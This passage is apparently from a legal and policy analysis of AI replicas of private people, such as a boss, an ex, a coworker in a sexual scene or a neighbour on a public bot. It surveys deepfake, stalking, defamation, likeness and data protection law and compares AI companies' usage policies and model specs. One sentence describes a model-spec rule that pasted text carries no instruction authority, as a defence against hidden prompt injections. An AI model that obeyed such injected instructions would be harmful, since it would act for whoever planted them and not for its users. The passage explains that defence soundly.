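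The DEFIANCE Act would be somewhat broader about identification, because it would let information shown with an image, such as a caption, establish who the person is. But the image would still have to be indistinguishable from a real picture of that person, so a caption under a picture of a stranger might not be enough.

If the model speaks in a clone of the coworker's voice, the American and English image offences still do not apply. This gap is the hardest to justify, because a realistic recording can deceive a listener much as a fake video deceives a viewer. The EU directive goes further by referring to "images, videos or similar material", and its introductory recitals mention audio clips, but the user would still have to make the recording public to commit an offence. In South Korea, creating the recording could be an offence even if the user never shared it.

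| Law | Text only | Realistic sexual picture of the coworker | Sexual audio in her cloned voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (US) | Outside | A crime to publish or threaten to publish | Outside |
| DEFIANCE Act (US bill) | Outside | She could sue over sharing, and sometimes over making | Outside |
| England and Wales | Outside | A crime to make, share or threaten to share | Outside |
| EU directive | Apparently outside | A crime to make public | Apparently a crime to make public |
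| South Korea | Outside | A crime to make, possess or share | A crime to make, possess or share |

It is less clear whether the EU's new ban on AI systems covers voice. Abreu Advogados refers to intimate "material", which could include audio. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, refers to intimate images. Cuatrecasas mentions an exception for changes that do not increase the exposure of intimate parts, which suggests that the drafters were mainly thinking of pictures.

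One American bill, the NO FAKES Act, does address voice. It would create the first federal right over AI-generated replicas of a person's voice and likeness, with platforms liable for up to $750,000 per work, according to Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee was due to vote on it on June 18. The bill is not specifically about sexual content, and a right over voice and likeness would not cover an erotic story that only uses someone's name.

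Searches found no statute or 2026 bill aimed at sexual text about an identifiable adult. Obscenity laws can cover text, but they concern how offensive the material is, not whom it describes. A scene that named the coworker would be no more obscene than the same scene with an invented name, even though being named would matter a great deal to her. Harassment and data protection law may protect her in some cases, particularly if the user sends her the text or publishes it.

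### Sexual text about minors

Countries treat sexual writing about minors much more severely, though their laws differ. Canada's law on child sexual abuse material expressly covers writing whose dominant characteristic is the description, for a sexual purpose, of sexual activity with someone under 18. In *R. v. Sharpe* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada made a narrow exception for material that a person creates alone and keeps only for personal use. A user who has a model write the text might not qualify, since it is doubtful that the user created it alone.

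US federal law on child pornography concerns visual material, so prosecutors use obscenity law against written stories. In 2022, a federal appeals court upheld most of the convictions of a Texas man whose website published stories about the sexual abuse of children. England's Obscene Publications Act also covers writing. The EU's rules on minors focus on imagery. *Overlapping offences, divergent logics* (Rigotti, Pasvanti Gkioka and colleagues, 2025) examines how those rules fit with the 2024 directive.

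These differences hardly affect what a model should do, because such content is off limits everywhere. But they show that legislatures can extend a sexual offence to text when they consider the harm serious enough.

### Whether the law should reach text about adults

The reasons legislatures give for banning sexual deepfakes are also an argument for covering text. The findings in the DEFIANCE Act say that victims "lose control over their likeness and identity" and that labeling a deepfake as fake does not undo the harm. Someone can lose control over their identity without a picture, since an erotic scene that gives a coworker's name, job and way of talking also uses her identity without permission, and the model invents her consent. Keeping the scene private does not fully answer this concern, because England now punishes people for making sexual deepfakes even if nobody else will see them.

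But the image laws apply only to pictures that look real, a limit with no obvious equivalent for text. They exclude most cartoons, paintings and satire, but cover images that people could mistake for evidence of something that happened. A reader cannot tell from the look of an erotic paragraph whether it describes a real event, so a law on text would need some other limit.

If intimate image abuse law covered all sexual writing about identifiable people, it would include diaries, memoirs and novels based on former lovers. It would also include a rape survivor's account of the attack, which describes sexual acts by a person who has not agreed to be described. An exception for true accounts would help only survivors who could prove what had happened. Limiting the law to text written by a model would spare most of these writers, but it would be hard to explain why the same paragraph is lawful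 if the user types it.

In the United States, a law against private text would also face serious constitutional problems. The Supreme Court held in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that the government could not punish someone merely for possessing obscene material at home. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), it struck down a ban on sexual images that appeared to show minors but involved no real children. The Court distinguished such images from altered pictures of identifiable children, which affect the interests of a real child. Supporters of a law on text could argue that the coworker is real too, but this would extend a point about pictures of children to private writing about adults.

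Such a law would also be hard to enforce without reading private conversations. The coworker usually does not know about the scene, so the police would have to learn of it from the AI company or by searching the user's device. A company required to look for these scenes would have to examine many lawful private conversations, including requests for advice about sex with a named spouse, to protect people from scenes they would probably never discover.

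Requiring platforms to remove published text could be easy to abuse, even though it might seem less intrusive. Miers accepts that non-consensual intimate imagery is a serious harm, yet calls the TAKE IT DOWN Act "a weapon of mass censorship" because of its removal system. The concern about excessive removal is plausible because the Act protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith, while those that wrongly leave an image up risk a penalty. If the same system applied to text, a man whom a survivor had named could demand the removal of what she wrote, and the platform would have 48 hours to decide who was telling the truth.

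The case for covering voice is much stronger. A cloned voice can identify someone without a name, and a realistic recording can pass as genuine. A law covering voice could therefore keep the realism requirement that limits the image offences. South Korea's law already covers voice.

There is also a reasonable case for a narrow law on public chatbots that offer sexual conversation in the name of a private individual. Florence's chatbots showed how dangerous such bots can be, and because they are public, authorities could investigate them without searching anyone's private conversations. The law would have to allow fiction and satire, but it could focus on bots that invite strangers to treat the person as sexually available.

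The objections to criminalising private text about adults seem stronger than the case for it. They are much weaker against a company's decision not to let its model write such text, because the user can still write it without the model and nobody goes to prison.

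## What other law says about imitating a private person

A replica that involves no intimate image can still break the law, but usually only once it affects the person imitated or reaches anyone but the user. Stalking, defamation and likeness law all require something like this. Data protection law is the main exception, because it regulates what companies do with information about people even if only the user sees the result.

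### Stalking and harassment

James Florence's seven cyberstalking convictions were for campaigns that went far beyond his chatbots. Under the US federal statute, printed in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 2261A*, someone who uses an online service commits stalking if they:

1. intend to kill, injure, harass or intimidate another person, or to put that person under surveillance for one of those purposes;
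2. engage in a "course of conduct"; and
3. by doing so, put the person in reasonable fear of death or serious injury, or cause substantial emotional distress, try to cause it, or act in a way that would reasonably be expected to cause it.

The fear or distress can also concern a close relative or partner, and the fear can be for a pet or a horse. A neighbouring section of the code defines a course of conduct as a pattern of two or more acts that show a continuity of purpose, so one cruel message is not enough for a federal stalking conviction.

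The third element can sometimes be met even if the victim suffered no distress, as long as a reasonable person would have expected some. But a user who keeps a replica secret and has no plan to reveal it has little reason to expect it to distress anyone.

The salary talk does not meet the first element, intent, because the employee wants a raise and does not want to harass the boss. A user who talks to a replica of an ex every night for a year has acted repeatedly, but without the necessary intent. That could change if the user starts sending the ex the replica's declarations of love, or uses the old messages to work out where the ex will be on Thursday evenings. The crime would then consist mainly of sending the messages or pursuing the ex, and the replica would be evidence of the user's state of mind.

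The statute fits a malicious public bot like Florence's much better, although he did so much else to the professor that his case does not show whether one chatbot would be enough to violate it. Publishing a bot is a single act, even if the bot goes on to have a thousand conversations, so a prosecutor might have to point to further acts, such as later edits or a new copy posted after the first came down. A bot that its maker intended as a joke would fall outside the statute even if it terrified the neighbour.

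English law is more helpful to that neighbour. The Protection from Harassment Act 1997 also requires conduct on at least two occasions, but it covers people who ought to have known that they were harassing someone. A sincere belief that the bot was funny is therefore not necessarily a defence.

### Defamation

A person can sue for defamation if someone publishes a false statement of fact that damages their reputation. In defamation law, publishing means communicating the statement to at least one person other than the one it is about, so a lie in a diary that nobody else reads is not defamation.

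Whether a private role-play is like the diary depends on who counts as the speaker. If the model is the user's writing tool, the user has spoken only to themselves. If the AI company is the speaker, the user is a third party who has received the statement, and one recipient is enough.

In an American case, OpenAI won on grounds other than a lack of publication. In 2023, a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it falsely said that the Georgia radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI, and a Georgia court ruled for the company in May 2025. It held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position, who had seen warnings about errors, would not have taken the answer as fact. It also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he was entitled to damages.

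The point about the reasonable reader applies more strongly to the salary talk. An employee who asks a model to play a difficult boss, and hears the character admit to padding his expenses, knows the character exists because they asked for it. The case of the rebuilt ex is less certain. A user may well believe a replica that confesses to an affair, but the court would ask whether a reasonable person would believe it, and a lonely former partner may not judge it as a reasonable person would.

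Calling something fiction does not always prevent liability. In *Bindrim v. Mitchell* (1979), a California appeals court allowed a psychologist who ran nude therapy sessions to recover damages from a novelist. The character in her novel had a different name and looked nothing like him, but readers who knew his work could recognize him. A public bot that uses the neighbour's real name leaves little doubt about who it depicts. Its visitors may know the conversation is artificial and still assume the biography is true.

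Defamation law has a large gap, though, because it covers only false statements. The most dangerous thing Florence's chatbots could disclose was the professor's home address, which was accurate. The invitation to visit was false, and she might have sued over what it implied about her, but a lawsuit is a slow way to stop strangers from coming to her house.

The salary talk can also become defamatory after it ends. If the employee sends colleagues a screenshot in which the simulated boss says he never promotes mothers, and presents the exchange as real, the employee has published a false statement about what the boss said. The model's part in writing it does not excuse the employee.

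### Rights over a name or a face

In 1902, New York's highest court rejected a claim by Abigail Roberson, a teenager whose portrait a flour company had printed on thousands of advertisements without asking her. The decision was so unpopular that the state legislature passed a law the next year. The law still prohibits using a living person's name or picture for advertising or trade without written consent. California has a similar statute for names, voices, photographs and likenesses used on products or in advertising.

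These laws began with a private person's complaint, but they cover only the kind of use she complained about. This limit protects speech, because newspapers, biographers and satirists all use people's names without asking, and a general ban would let the people they write about veto their work. It also means the laws help most when a likeness has a market price, though California sets minimum damages of $750, which helps people whose likeness has no market value.

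The users in the salary talk and rebuilt ex cases are not advertising or selling anything. The public bot's maker probably isn't either, but the platform may earn money from subscriptions, and the neighbour could argue that the platform is using her name for trade. Some states also let people sue when someone uses their identity and benefits in other ways.

The NO FAKES Act would go further by creating a federal right over AI replicas of a person's voice and likeness. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously advanced the bill on June 18 (McDermott, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*), but it still needs votes in both chambers. Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn's bipartisan NO FAKES Act* (2026) describes it as protecting the "voice and visual likeness of all Americans", so the neighbour would not need to be famous. Platforms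 would have to remove deepfakes that the person portrayed had not licensed, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

The bill would not cover a text-only replica. It probably would not cover a bot like the one of Jennifer Crecente either, which combined typed conversation with a real yearbook photo, because the photo was not AI-generated.

In 2025, Denmark's government proposed adding this protection to copyright law. Its draft would let people object when someone publishes a realistic digital imitation of their physical characteristics, such as their face or voice, without consent. The right would last until 50 years after death, with exceptions for satire and parody. It would not depend on commercial use, which makes it more useful to an ordinary person than the New York statute. But it would not cover the rebuilt ex, because that imitation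 is not shared with the public and copies a way of writing, not a physical characteristic.

Lawmakers have good reason to hesitate over text, because a manner of writing identifies a person less reliably than a face does. Thousands of people write "let's gooooo" to their friends, for example. A right over someone's manner of writing would be hard to define and easy to use against parody. A right over being named as the speaker of invented words would be clearer, but it would also restrict many novels.

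### Data protection

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does cover text, because it applies to any information relating to an identifiable living person. That includes the ex's messages, the user's description of the boss and invented details about either of them in a replica's output. The United Kingdom has kept a very similar law. The United States has no general federal equivalent, so protection there depends largely on the state.

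The GDPR does not apply to an individual's "purely personal or household activity". Without this *household exemption*, anyone with a diary or an address book would have to answer their friends' formal requests to see its contents.

The EU's highest court has interpreted the exemption narrowly. *Lindqvist* (2003), decided under an earlier law with the same exemption, concerned a Swedish church volunteer whose web pages about her fellow volunteers mentioned that one had injured her foot. The pages were friendly, but the court held that they were not a household activity because anyone on the internet could read them. The same reasoning would apply to a public bot that imitates someone affectionately.

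The salary talk is a slightly harder case because the regulation's introductory recitals exclude activities connected with professional or commercial work from the exemption. Preparing to ask for one's own raise seems personal enough to qualify, but a manager who rehearses dismissing a named employee is doing the employer's work and probably cannot claim the exemption.

| Situation | Person or employer who sets up the replica | AI company |
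|---|---|---|
| Salary talk | Probably exempt | Covered |
| Rebuilt ex on a company's service | Exempt while it stays private | Covered |
| Rebuilt ex on the user's own computer | Exempt while it stays private | Receives no data |
| Public bot | Covered | Covered |
| Employer's replica of a former worker | Covered | Covered |

The regulation covers the company even if its user is exempt because, according to its recitals, it still applies to those who provide the means for household processing. A company might reply that it only handles the data on the user's behalf, but that argument is weak if the company keeps the conversations or trains models on them for its own purposes.

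The company therefore needs a lawful ground for handling the ex's messages. It can't rely on the ex's consent, so it would probably claim a "legitimate interest", which is valid only if the ex's interests do not override it. That claim is easy to make for a three-sentence description of a boss but much harder for years of intimate messages, especially since information about health or sex life requires a further justification.

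A company that obtains someone's data from another person must normally tell them within a month. It doesn't have to if this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, and a company with only a first name and some old messages may have no way to find the ex. She then has a right to see the data, and perhaps to have it deleted, but doesn't know the company has it.

The GDPR also requires companies to take reasonable steps to correct or erase inaccurate data. This is hard to apply to replicas, which are designed to produce things the person never said. Whether their output counts as inaccurate depends largely on how it is presented. A saved rehearsal in which a simulated boss refuses a raise is an accurate record of the rehearsal, but a public bot's statement to visitors that a neighbour has been to prison is a claim about her that could be inaccurate.

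In March 2025, the privacy group noyb filed a complaint in Norway on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. ChatGPT had falsely described him as the murderer of two of his children, while getting details such as his home town right. noyb argues that a general notice that the model makes mistakes does not satisfy the accuracy rule. If regulators agree, a label on a public bot would not satisfy it either.

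Deleting an uploaded chat log is simple, but removing its data from a model fine-tuned on it is difficult. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, said in December 2024 that authorities must decide case by case whether a trained model still contains personal data. Even if an erasure request succeeded, the exempt user would still have the original messages and could upload them elsewhere.

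#### An employer's replica of a former worker

An employer cannot use the household exemption. It also usually cannot rely on consent given during employment, because regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer. A former employee may be freer to refuse.

The employer would instead have to show that it has a legitimate interest and that the replica is compatible with the purpose for which it collected the messages. Keeping a departed engineer's technical documents would probably meet both conditions. A persona that keeps answering questions in the engineer's name is much harder to justify, and the engineer could object to it.

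Qian and Yu argue that European and Chinese data protection laws leave gaps here because they regulate personal data, while much of what an employer wants is know-how, such as judgment built up through practice. They are right about the know-how. The line might fall between COLLEAGUE.SKILL's separate tracks. A code-review checklist with the name removed may no longer be personal data, but a file on how one engineer talks clearly is.

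Qian and Yu also complain that data protection law gives workers no right to a share of what their replicas earn, even if workers may be able to object to the replicas. They want companies, unions and workers to negotiate over this.

### China's rules on human-like AI

China has rules specifically for AI with a human-like personality, which took effect on July 15, 2026. They do not require consent from a person the AI imitates. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) describes them as a response to emotional dependence, psychological harm and the exploitation of vulnerable users.

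City-Yuwa, a Japanese law firm, translated the full text of the rules as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The rules cover services offered to the public that imitate a person's character, ways of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. They expressly include text, so a company that offered to imitate people's exes using chat logs would be covered even if the replicas had no face or voice.

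Most of the duties protect the user. A service must remind users to watch their time after every two hours of continuous use, let them leave easily, and avoid fostering dependence that damages their real relationships. It may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors. The person imitated has less protection. Providers may not generate content that defames others or infringes their rights, must use training data from lawful sources, and must accept complaints from the public as well as from users. An ex who discovered a replica of herself could therefore complain, but no one would have needed her consent to create it.

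CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI* describes a clause in an earlier draft of China's rules that would have stopped providers from simulating an elderly user's relatives or specific acquaintances. The clause appeared among protections for elderly users, so it was probably meant to protect them rather than the people being imitated. The final text drops the clause and encourages companionship services for older people.

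The salary talk is outside these rules, which exclude work assistants and educational services that involve no continuing emotional interaction. An employer's internal replica is probably outside them too, because the final rules cover only services for the public. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* notes that the draft also left out companies' in-house use.

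On April 3, 2026, China's internet regulator published a separate draft on "digital virtual humans". It would ban using other people's personal information to create digital humans without their consent, GDN Online reports. Using sensitive information would require the person's separate consent, which they could withdraw, according to Huanqiu's *网信办拟出台新规 全流程规范数字虚拟人服务*. But the draft defines a digital human as a virtual image that simulates human appearance, according to CTILS's *Analysis of China's Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026). A text-only replica of an ex would therefore not be covered. After the consultation closed on May 6, Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* listed the draft as still under consideration.

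China's Supreme People's Court made the broadest statement about consent in its guidelines on AI disputes, issued on September 7, 2026. As Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) puts it, people cannot use AI to "create or distribute" recognizable digital replicas of others without consent. If courts read "create" literally, a replica could infringe someone's rights even if it is never made public.

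It is less clear whether imitating someone in text alone is enough. Newsgd's *China's top court issues guidelines for AI disputes, targeting deepfakes, price discrimination* reports that the guidelines cover a recognizable "virtual avatar" made from someone's name *or* likeness. The mention of names supports including a chatbot that uses a person's name, but "avatar" suggests something visible.

An earlier case supports the broader reading. *虚拟数字人系列之二* (何, 宋 and colleagues) discusses a dispute over "AI companion" software that was named a model case in 2022. Users had created chat companions with a celebrity's name and portrait and taught them how to talk. The Beijing Internet Court held the company responsible because it had designed the product around such characters and so could not claim to be a neutral host. However, the companions used the person's portrait as well as imitating their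 speech, and that person was a celebrity, not a private individual.

Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the guidelines direct courts in applying existing statutes and do not create new law. A claimant must generally prove fault. A provider can be liable if it fails to act promptly after receiving proper notice of infringing content, and a user can be liable for deliberately prompting a model to produce such content. Xinhua adds that in urgent cases people can ask for an injunction before the harm becomes hard to repair.

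The neighbour would have a fairly strong claim under these rules, particularly if the bot had her picture. She could also claim for invasion of privacy if the bot gave out private details that its maker had used AI to find. Close relatives can sue over unauthorized likenesses that damage a dead person's name, image or reputation, which would help a father in Drew Crecente's position. The ex's claim is weaker in practice because she would have to discover a private conversation and then prove fault. A court would be unlikely to apply the guidelines to an employee who typed in a boss's name to practise asking for a raise.

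### Britain's rules for chatbot services

Britain's Online Safety Act regulates services, so whether it covers a replica depends mostly on whether other people can use the replica. Ofcom said in a 2024 letter that a site is a regulated "user-to-user service" if its users can make chatbots and offer them to one another. Ofcom specifically included tools for making bots that mimic real people. Whatever such a bot writes counts as user-generated content, just as if its maker had typed it.

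A site hosting the public bot must therefore assess the risk of illegal content, quickly remove any it finds, and provide an easy way to complain. Ofcom can fine sites that fail to do so. These duties don't make imitation illegal, however. A bot that urges strangers to visit the neighbour's house may well involve an offence, but one that impersonates her while discussing hedges probably doesn't, in which case the Act's duties on illegal content would not require the site to remove it.

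Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) lists three conditions that together put a chatbot outside the Act: people can interact only with the bot and not with other users, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornographic content. A user could therefore have the same salary talk on a regulated chatbot with web search or an unregulated one without it, even though web search has nothing to do with imitating the boss.

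In February 2026, the British government said it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbot providers. At the end of March, the law firm RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026) still described many standalone chatbots as outside the Act. The extension would do little to protect an ex recreated as a chatbot, because a private conversation with a replica is not in itself illegal content. The Act does let people report content about themselves on services they do not use, which helps a neighbour who has found a bot imitating them.

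## What AI companies' rules allow and forbid

The law does not restrict most private text role-play, so what a model will do depends largely on the company that runs it. Several AI companies publish two kinds of rules. A usage policy covers what people may do with a product, and anyone who breaks it can lose their account. A second document covers how the model should behave, and the company trains the model to follow it.

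The difference matters in the salary talk, where a model can play the boss without breaking any rule, and the employee can later break the usage policy by passing off a screenshot of the role-play as a real exchange. No rule for the model could prevent that. A model may also decline a request that its company's usage policy permits.

### What OpenAI's users may do

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, mention role-play only in the rules on minors. For adults, the most relevant rules ban harassment, defamation, "non-consensual intimate content", impersonation, and using someone's likeness without their consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists changes on training rival models, protecting minors, high-stakes decisions, national security and reselling access, but none on likeness, impersonation or intimate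 content involving adults.

The likeness ban applies when someone's likeness is used without their consent in a way that could confuse authenticity. None of the four absent parties has consented, so whether the ban applies depends on the other two conditions. The policy gives a photorealistic image and a voice as examples of a likeness, but it doesn't settle whether a name and a way of typing also count.

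Because of its last part, OpenAI's ban probably doesn't cover private role-play. An employee who asks a model to play their boss knows that the boss isn't there, and nobody else sees the conversation. The ban seems to apply only once the user shows the transcript to colleagues as if it were real. The last part does include the word "could", and any transcript might fool someone if it leaked. But if OpenAI meant it that broadly, it would exclude almost nothing, and OpenAI would have had no reason to add it.

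The ban on impersonation also seems to cover impersonation only in the narrow sense used here, because it appears in a list with deceit, fraud, scams and spam, under a general rule against manipulating or deceiving people.

The privacy rules are more likely to forbid simulating an ex. OpenAI forbids attempts to compromise other people's privacy, including attempts to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute individuals' private or sensitive information without their authorization". A program that reads ten years of messages and describes how the ex argues, sulks and makes up is profiling that person in any ordinary sense of the word. A user could answer that they received the messages legitimately and are showing them to nobody, so they have not compromised the ex's privacy. Both readings are reasonable, and the policy gives no example to settle the question.

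Other items on the privacy list are a poor fit for role-play if read literally. One forbids inferring a person's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, yet an employee rehearsing a salary talk might ask how the boss is likely to feel. The ban appears alongside others on facial recognition databases and social scoring, so it is presumably aimed at workplace surveillance. Applying it to the employee's rehearsal would be unreasonable, but it would fit much better if an employer used replicas of its staff to judge their moods.

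OpenAI's ban on intimate content that a person has not agreed to probably covers the sexual scene, since it is erotic text about a named coworker who knows nothing about it. Most intimate image abuse laws require a picture, but OpenAI's ban refers to "content", which can include text. The ban may still apply only to images, because companies often use such phrases that way and OpenAI does not define this one.

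OpenAI's rules for pictures have been much stricter than its rules for text. *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) forbade users to edit an image of any real person without that person's explicit consent, whatever the purpose. Taken literally, this would cover brightening a group photo. OpenAI's usage policies for conversation contain no such general consent rule.

### What OpenAI tells its models

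OpenAI describes how its models should behave in the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its "formal framework for model behavior". The October 2025 edition, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), ranks instructions by authority, with levels running from root at the top through system, developer and user to guideline. Nobody in a conversation can override a root rule. Even a hint can override a guideline. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly permits swearing.

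The person being role-played has no place in this ranking, but it determines who can remove their protections. If the Spec protected an ex only through a user-level default, the user could switch the protection off, and the user is the person the ex needs protection from. In a companion app, the developer could likewise remove a developer-level default. Only a root or system rule would bind both the user and the developer.

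The ex's own words do not help much either. Under the Spec, text that a user pastes in has no authority as an instruction, so if an uploaded message reads "please never show this to anyone", the model does not have to obey it, though it could still treat the message as evidence of what the ex wanted. The rule exists for a good reason, to stop hidden instructions in documents and web pages from taking control of the model.

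The 2025 edition also commits OpenAI to "safeguarding individuals' privacy in their interactions with AI". That wording fits users better than it fits people outside the conversation, who are not interacting with the AI.

OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment when their instructions do not explicitly address a situation, which is often the case when they play a private individual. The new edition groups its guidance under five values: a model should follow what people intend, limit harm, be honest and open about its work, strengthen people's ability to decide for themselves, and act with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following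 relevant social norms. A coworker portrayed in a sexual scene is plainly affected. However, OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach, and the intent that counts is that of the people giving instructions.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. The new text puts more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private personal information when it explains the purpose of root rules. This helps a neighbour whose address a public bot might give out. It does less for an ex whose messages are used to build a replica, because the user already has the messages and the replica shows them to no one else.

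Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples are too easy because several reasons support the same answer, so they don't show a model what to do in difficult cases. If he is right, this is a serious weakness for requests like recreating an ex, where the user's wishes and the ex's interests conflict and both matter.

The new edition of the Spec adds that a model should not get around a prohibition through delegation or indirect action. This is relevant to Muse's "fictional" double, because a model that declined to write a sexual scene with a real woman, then wrote it with an identical woman under another label, would arguably be getting around a prohibition. But the Spec governs OpenAI's models, and Muse belongs to Meta.

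OpenAI has become more permissive about sexual content since early 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the February 2025 edition allowed written erotica in appropriate contexts, and that OpenAI said it would keep its boundaries against harmful uses such as deepfakes. A passage quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI updated model spec today are we getting NSFW ChatGPT?* described "a hard line" against sexual deepfakes and revenge porn. Both terms usually refer to images, so the passage did not clearly cover a written sexual scene about a coworker.

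It is unclear whether the October 2026 edition keeps this hard line, or the older default that a model should assume users have the rights to what they upload. Mowshowitz found the two editions similar in philosophy and practice, with the "red line principles" unchanged, so the hard line probably survives in some form, although it was never one of those principles. The default about uploads may have changed, because OpenAI's release note, reprinted in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), mentions adjustments to "some behavioral defaults" without naming them.

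The first uncertainty has limited practical importance because the usage policies still ban non-consensual intimate content. The second matters more because a model that assumes the user has the rights to an archive has little reason to ask about the person who wrote half of it.

Some of OpenAI's other rules could restrict role-play with an ex, but they are meant to protect the user rather than the ex. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe a root-level section, "Respect real-world ties", added to the Spec in October 2025. It discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, with examples about emotional closeness, relationship advice and loneliness. A replica that told the user every night that it missed them would be hard to reconcile with this section. A single conversation to say goodbye might be allowed, even though it would expose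 the ex's messages just as much. The model should also refuse sexualized or violent immersive role-play with teenage users, under principles added to the Spec in December 2025.

### Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

Other companies draw the lines in different places. They revise their policies often, so the dates matter.

The version of Anthropic's usage policy that took effect in September 2025 prohibited all erotic chat, so it forbade the sexual scene whether the coworker was real or invented. It also prohibited misusing private information without permission, which could apply to the rebuilt ex, and using the model's output to convince people that they were talking to a human, which could apply to an unlabeled public bot.

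Anthropic's rules for Claude are in the constitution it published in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's rules of action. Anthropic asks Claude to care about people outside the conversation, and compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want without breaking the safety codes that protect others. Claude should weigh privacy, among other values, and whether the people who bear a risk have agreed to it. Statements in a role-play that the user set up do not count as lies.

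This guidance fits the salary talk easily. For the rebuilt ex, it gives Claude reasons to hesitate but doesn't settle whether to go ahead. That lets Claude treat three sentences about a boss differently from ten years of intimate messages, as it should. But an ex who discovers the replica can't cite a specific rule against it, and two conversations with similar facts could end differently.

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, as revised in December 2024, forbade impersonating a person, living or dead, without disclosure and in order to deceive. This wording permits the salary talk more clearly than OpenAI's does. The policy also prohibited content made for sexual gratification, with possible exceptions for artistic and educational work, and the use of personal data without legally required consent. It is hard to tell whether the consent rule covers the rebuilt ex, because the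 household exemption in European data protection law may mean that the user needs no consent. Google's separate guidelines for what its Gemini app should produce also exclude explicit descriptions of sexual acts.

Meta's rules depend on the product. People who download its Llama models agree to an acceptable use policy, which does not govern Muse. The 2025 version, for Llama 4, listed impersonating someone without consent as a form of deception and barred processing sensitive information about individuals without a legal right to do so. It had no general ban on erotica between adults.

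xAI, the maker of Grok, had a much shorter policy in 2025. It prohibited violating a person's privacy or right of publicity, and depicting people's likenesses in a pornographic manner. The latter plainly covers a sexual picture of a coworker. Whether a written scene "depicts" her "likeness" is open to argument, and Grok's willingness to write erotica makes the question more than theoretical.

### Character.AI and companion sites

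Of the rules covered here, only Character.AI's expressly protects private individuals. *Prohibition on Deceptive AI Personas and Impersonation*, a page from the policy tracker ConductAtlas, quotes it as forbidding users to impersonate "public figures or private individuals", or to "use someone's name, likeness, or persona without permission or outside of permissible contexts". The same page attributes to OpenAI a sentence about impersonation that is not in OpenAI's current policy, so Character.AI's wording may also have changed since ConductAtlas recorded it in May 2026.

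Read strictly, the rule requires consent for all four requests, including the salary talk, which uses a boss's name or persona without permission. The mention of "permissible contexts" suggests that Character.AI allows some uses, perhaps parody or private practice, but the quoted rule does not list them. A rule this broad is easier to defend for characters that users publish, since strangers can talk to them, than for a rehearsal that only the user sees.

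Companion sites that advertise unfiltered chat may restrict pictures much more than text. If CrushOn.ai had enforced its ban on images of real people, it would have removed a professor's picture from James Florence's chatbot but left the sexual conversation and her home address.

### The four requests compared

In the table, "allowed" means the closest clause does not cover the request, and "unclear" means the wording supports more than one answer. All entries concern users' conduct, so a model may still decline a request that the policy permits.

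| Policy | Salary talk | Rebuilt ex | Sexual scene, text only | Public bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Allowed: the likeness and impersonation bans concern deception | Unclear: ban on profiling people's private information without authorization | Probably forbidden: non-consensual intimate content | Forbidden if it could pass as real, harasses or gives out private details |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | Allowed: nobody mistakes the model for a human | Unclear: ban on misusing private information | Forbidden: erotic chat | Forbidden if it is meant to make visitors think they are talking to a human |
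| Google, December 2024 | Allowed: impersonation must be undisclosed and meant to deceive | Unclear: depends on whether the law requires consent | Forbidden: content for sexual gratification | Forbidden if undisclosed and meant to deceive |
| Meta, Llama 4, 2025 | Allowed: the impersonation ban concerns deception | Depends on a legal right to process sensitive information | Unaddressed as adult erotica, forbidden if it becomes harassment | Forbidden if it deceives people |
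| xAI, 2025 | Unaddressed, unless it violates privacy rights | Unclear: depends on privacy rights | Unclear: ban on pornographic depictions of a person's likeness | Forbidden if it violates privacy or publicity rights |
| Character.AI, May 2026 | Unclear: "permissible contexts" | Forbidden without permission, unless the context is permissible | Forbidden without permission, unless the context is permissible | Forbidden without permission, unless the context is permissible |

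The policies agree most about deception, which the salary talk doesn't involve. They agree least about the replica of an ex, mainly because companies wrote their privacy clauses to address problems such as surveillance, data theft and the disclosure of secrets, rather than replicas made from messages the user legitimately received.

Most of these policies also seem to allow a labeled, affectionate public bot of the neighbour. They forbid misleading visitors about what the bot is, but do not require the neighbour's permission. Character.AI does require permission, which is appropriate for a company whose main product is characters that people make for one another.

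### How an absent party can complain

OpenAI says it provides a simple way to report misuse. It also offers an appeal for people who think it has wrongly enforced a policy, usually users who have lost access. People cannot use the appeal to contest a replica of themselves.

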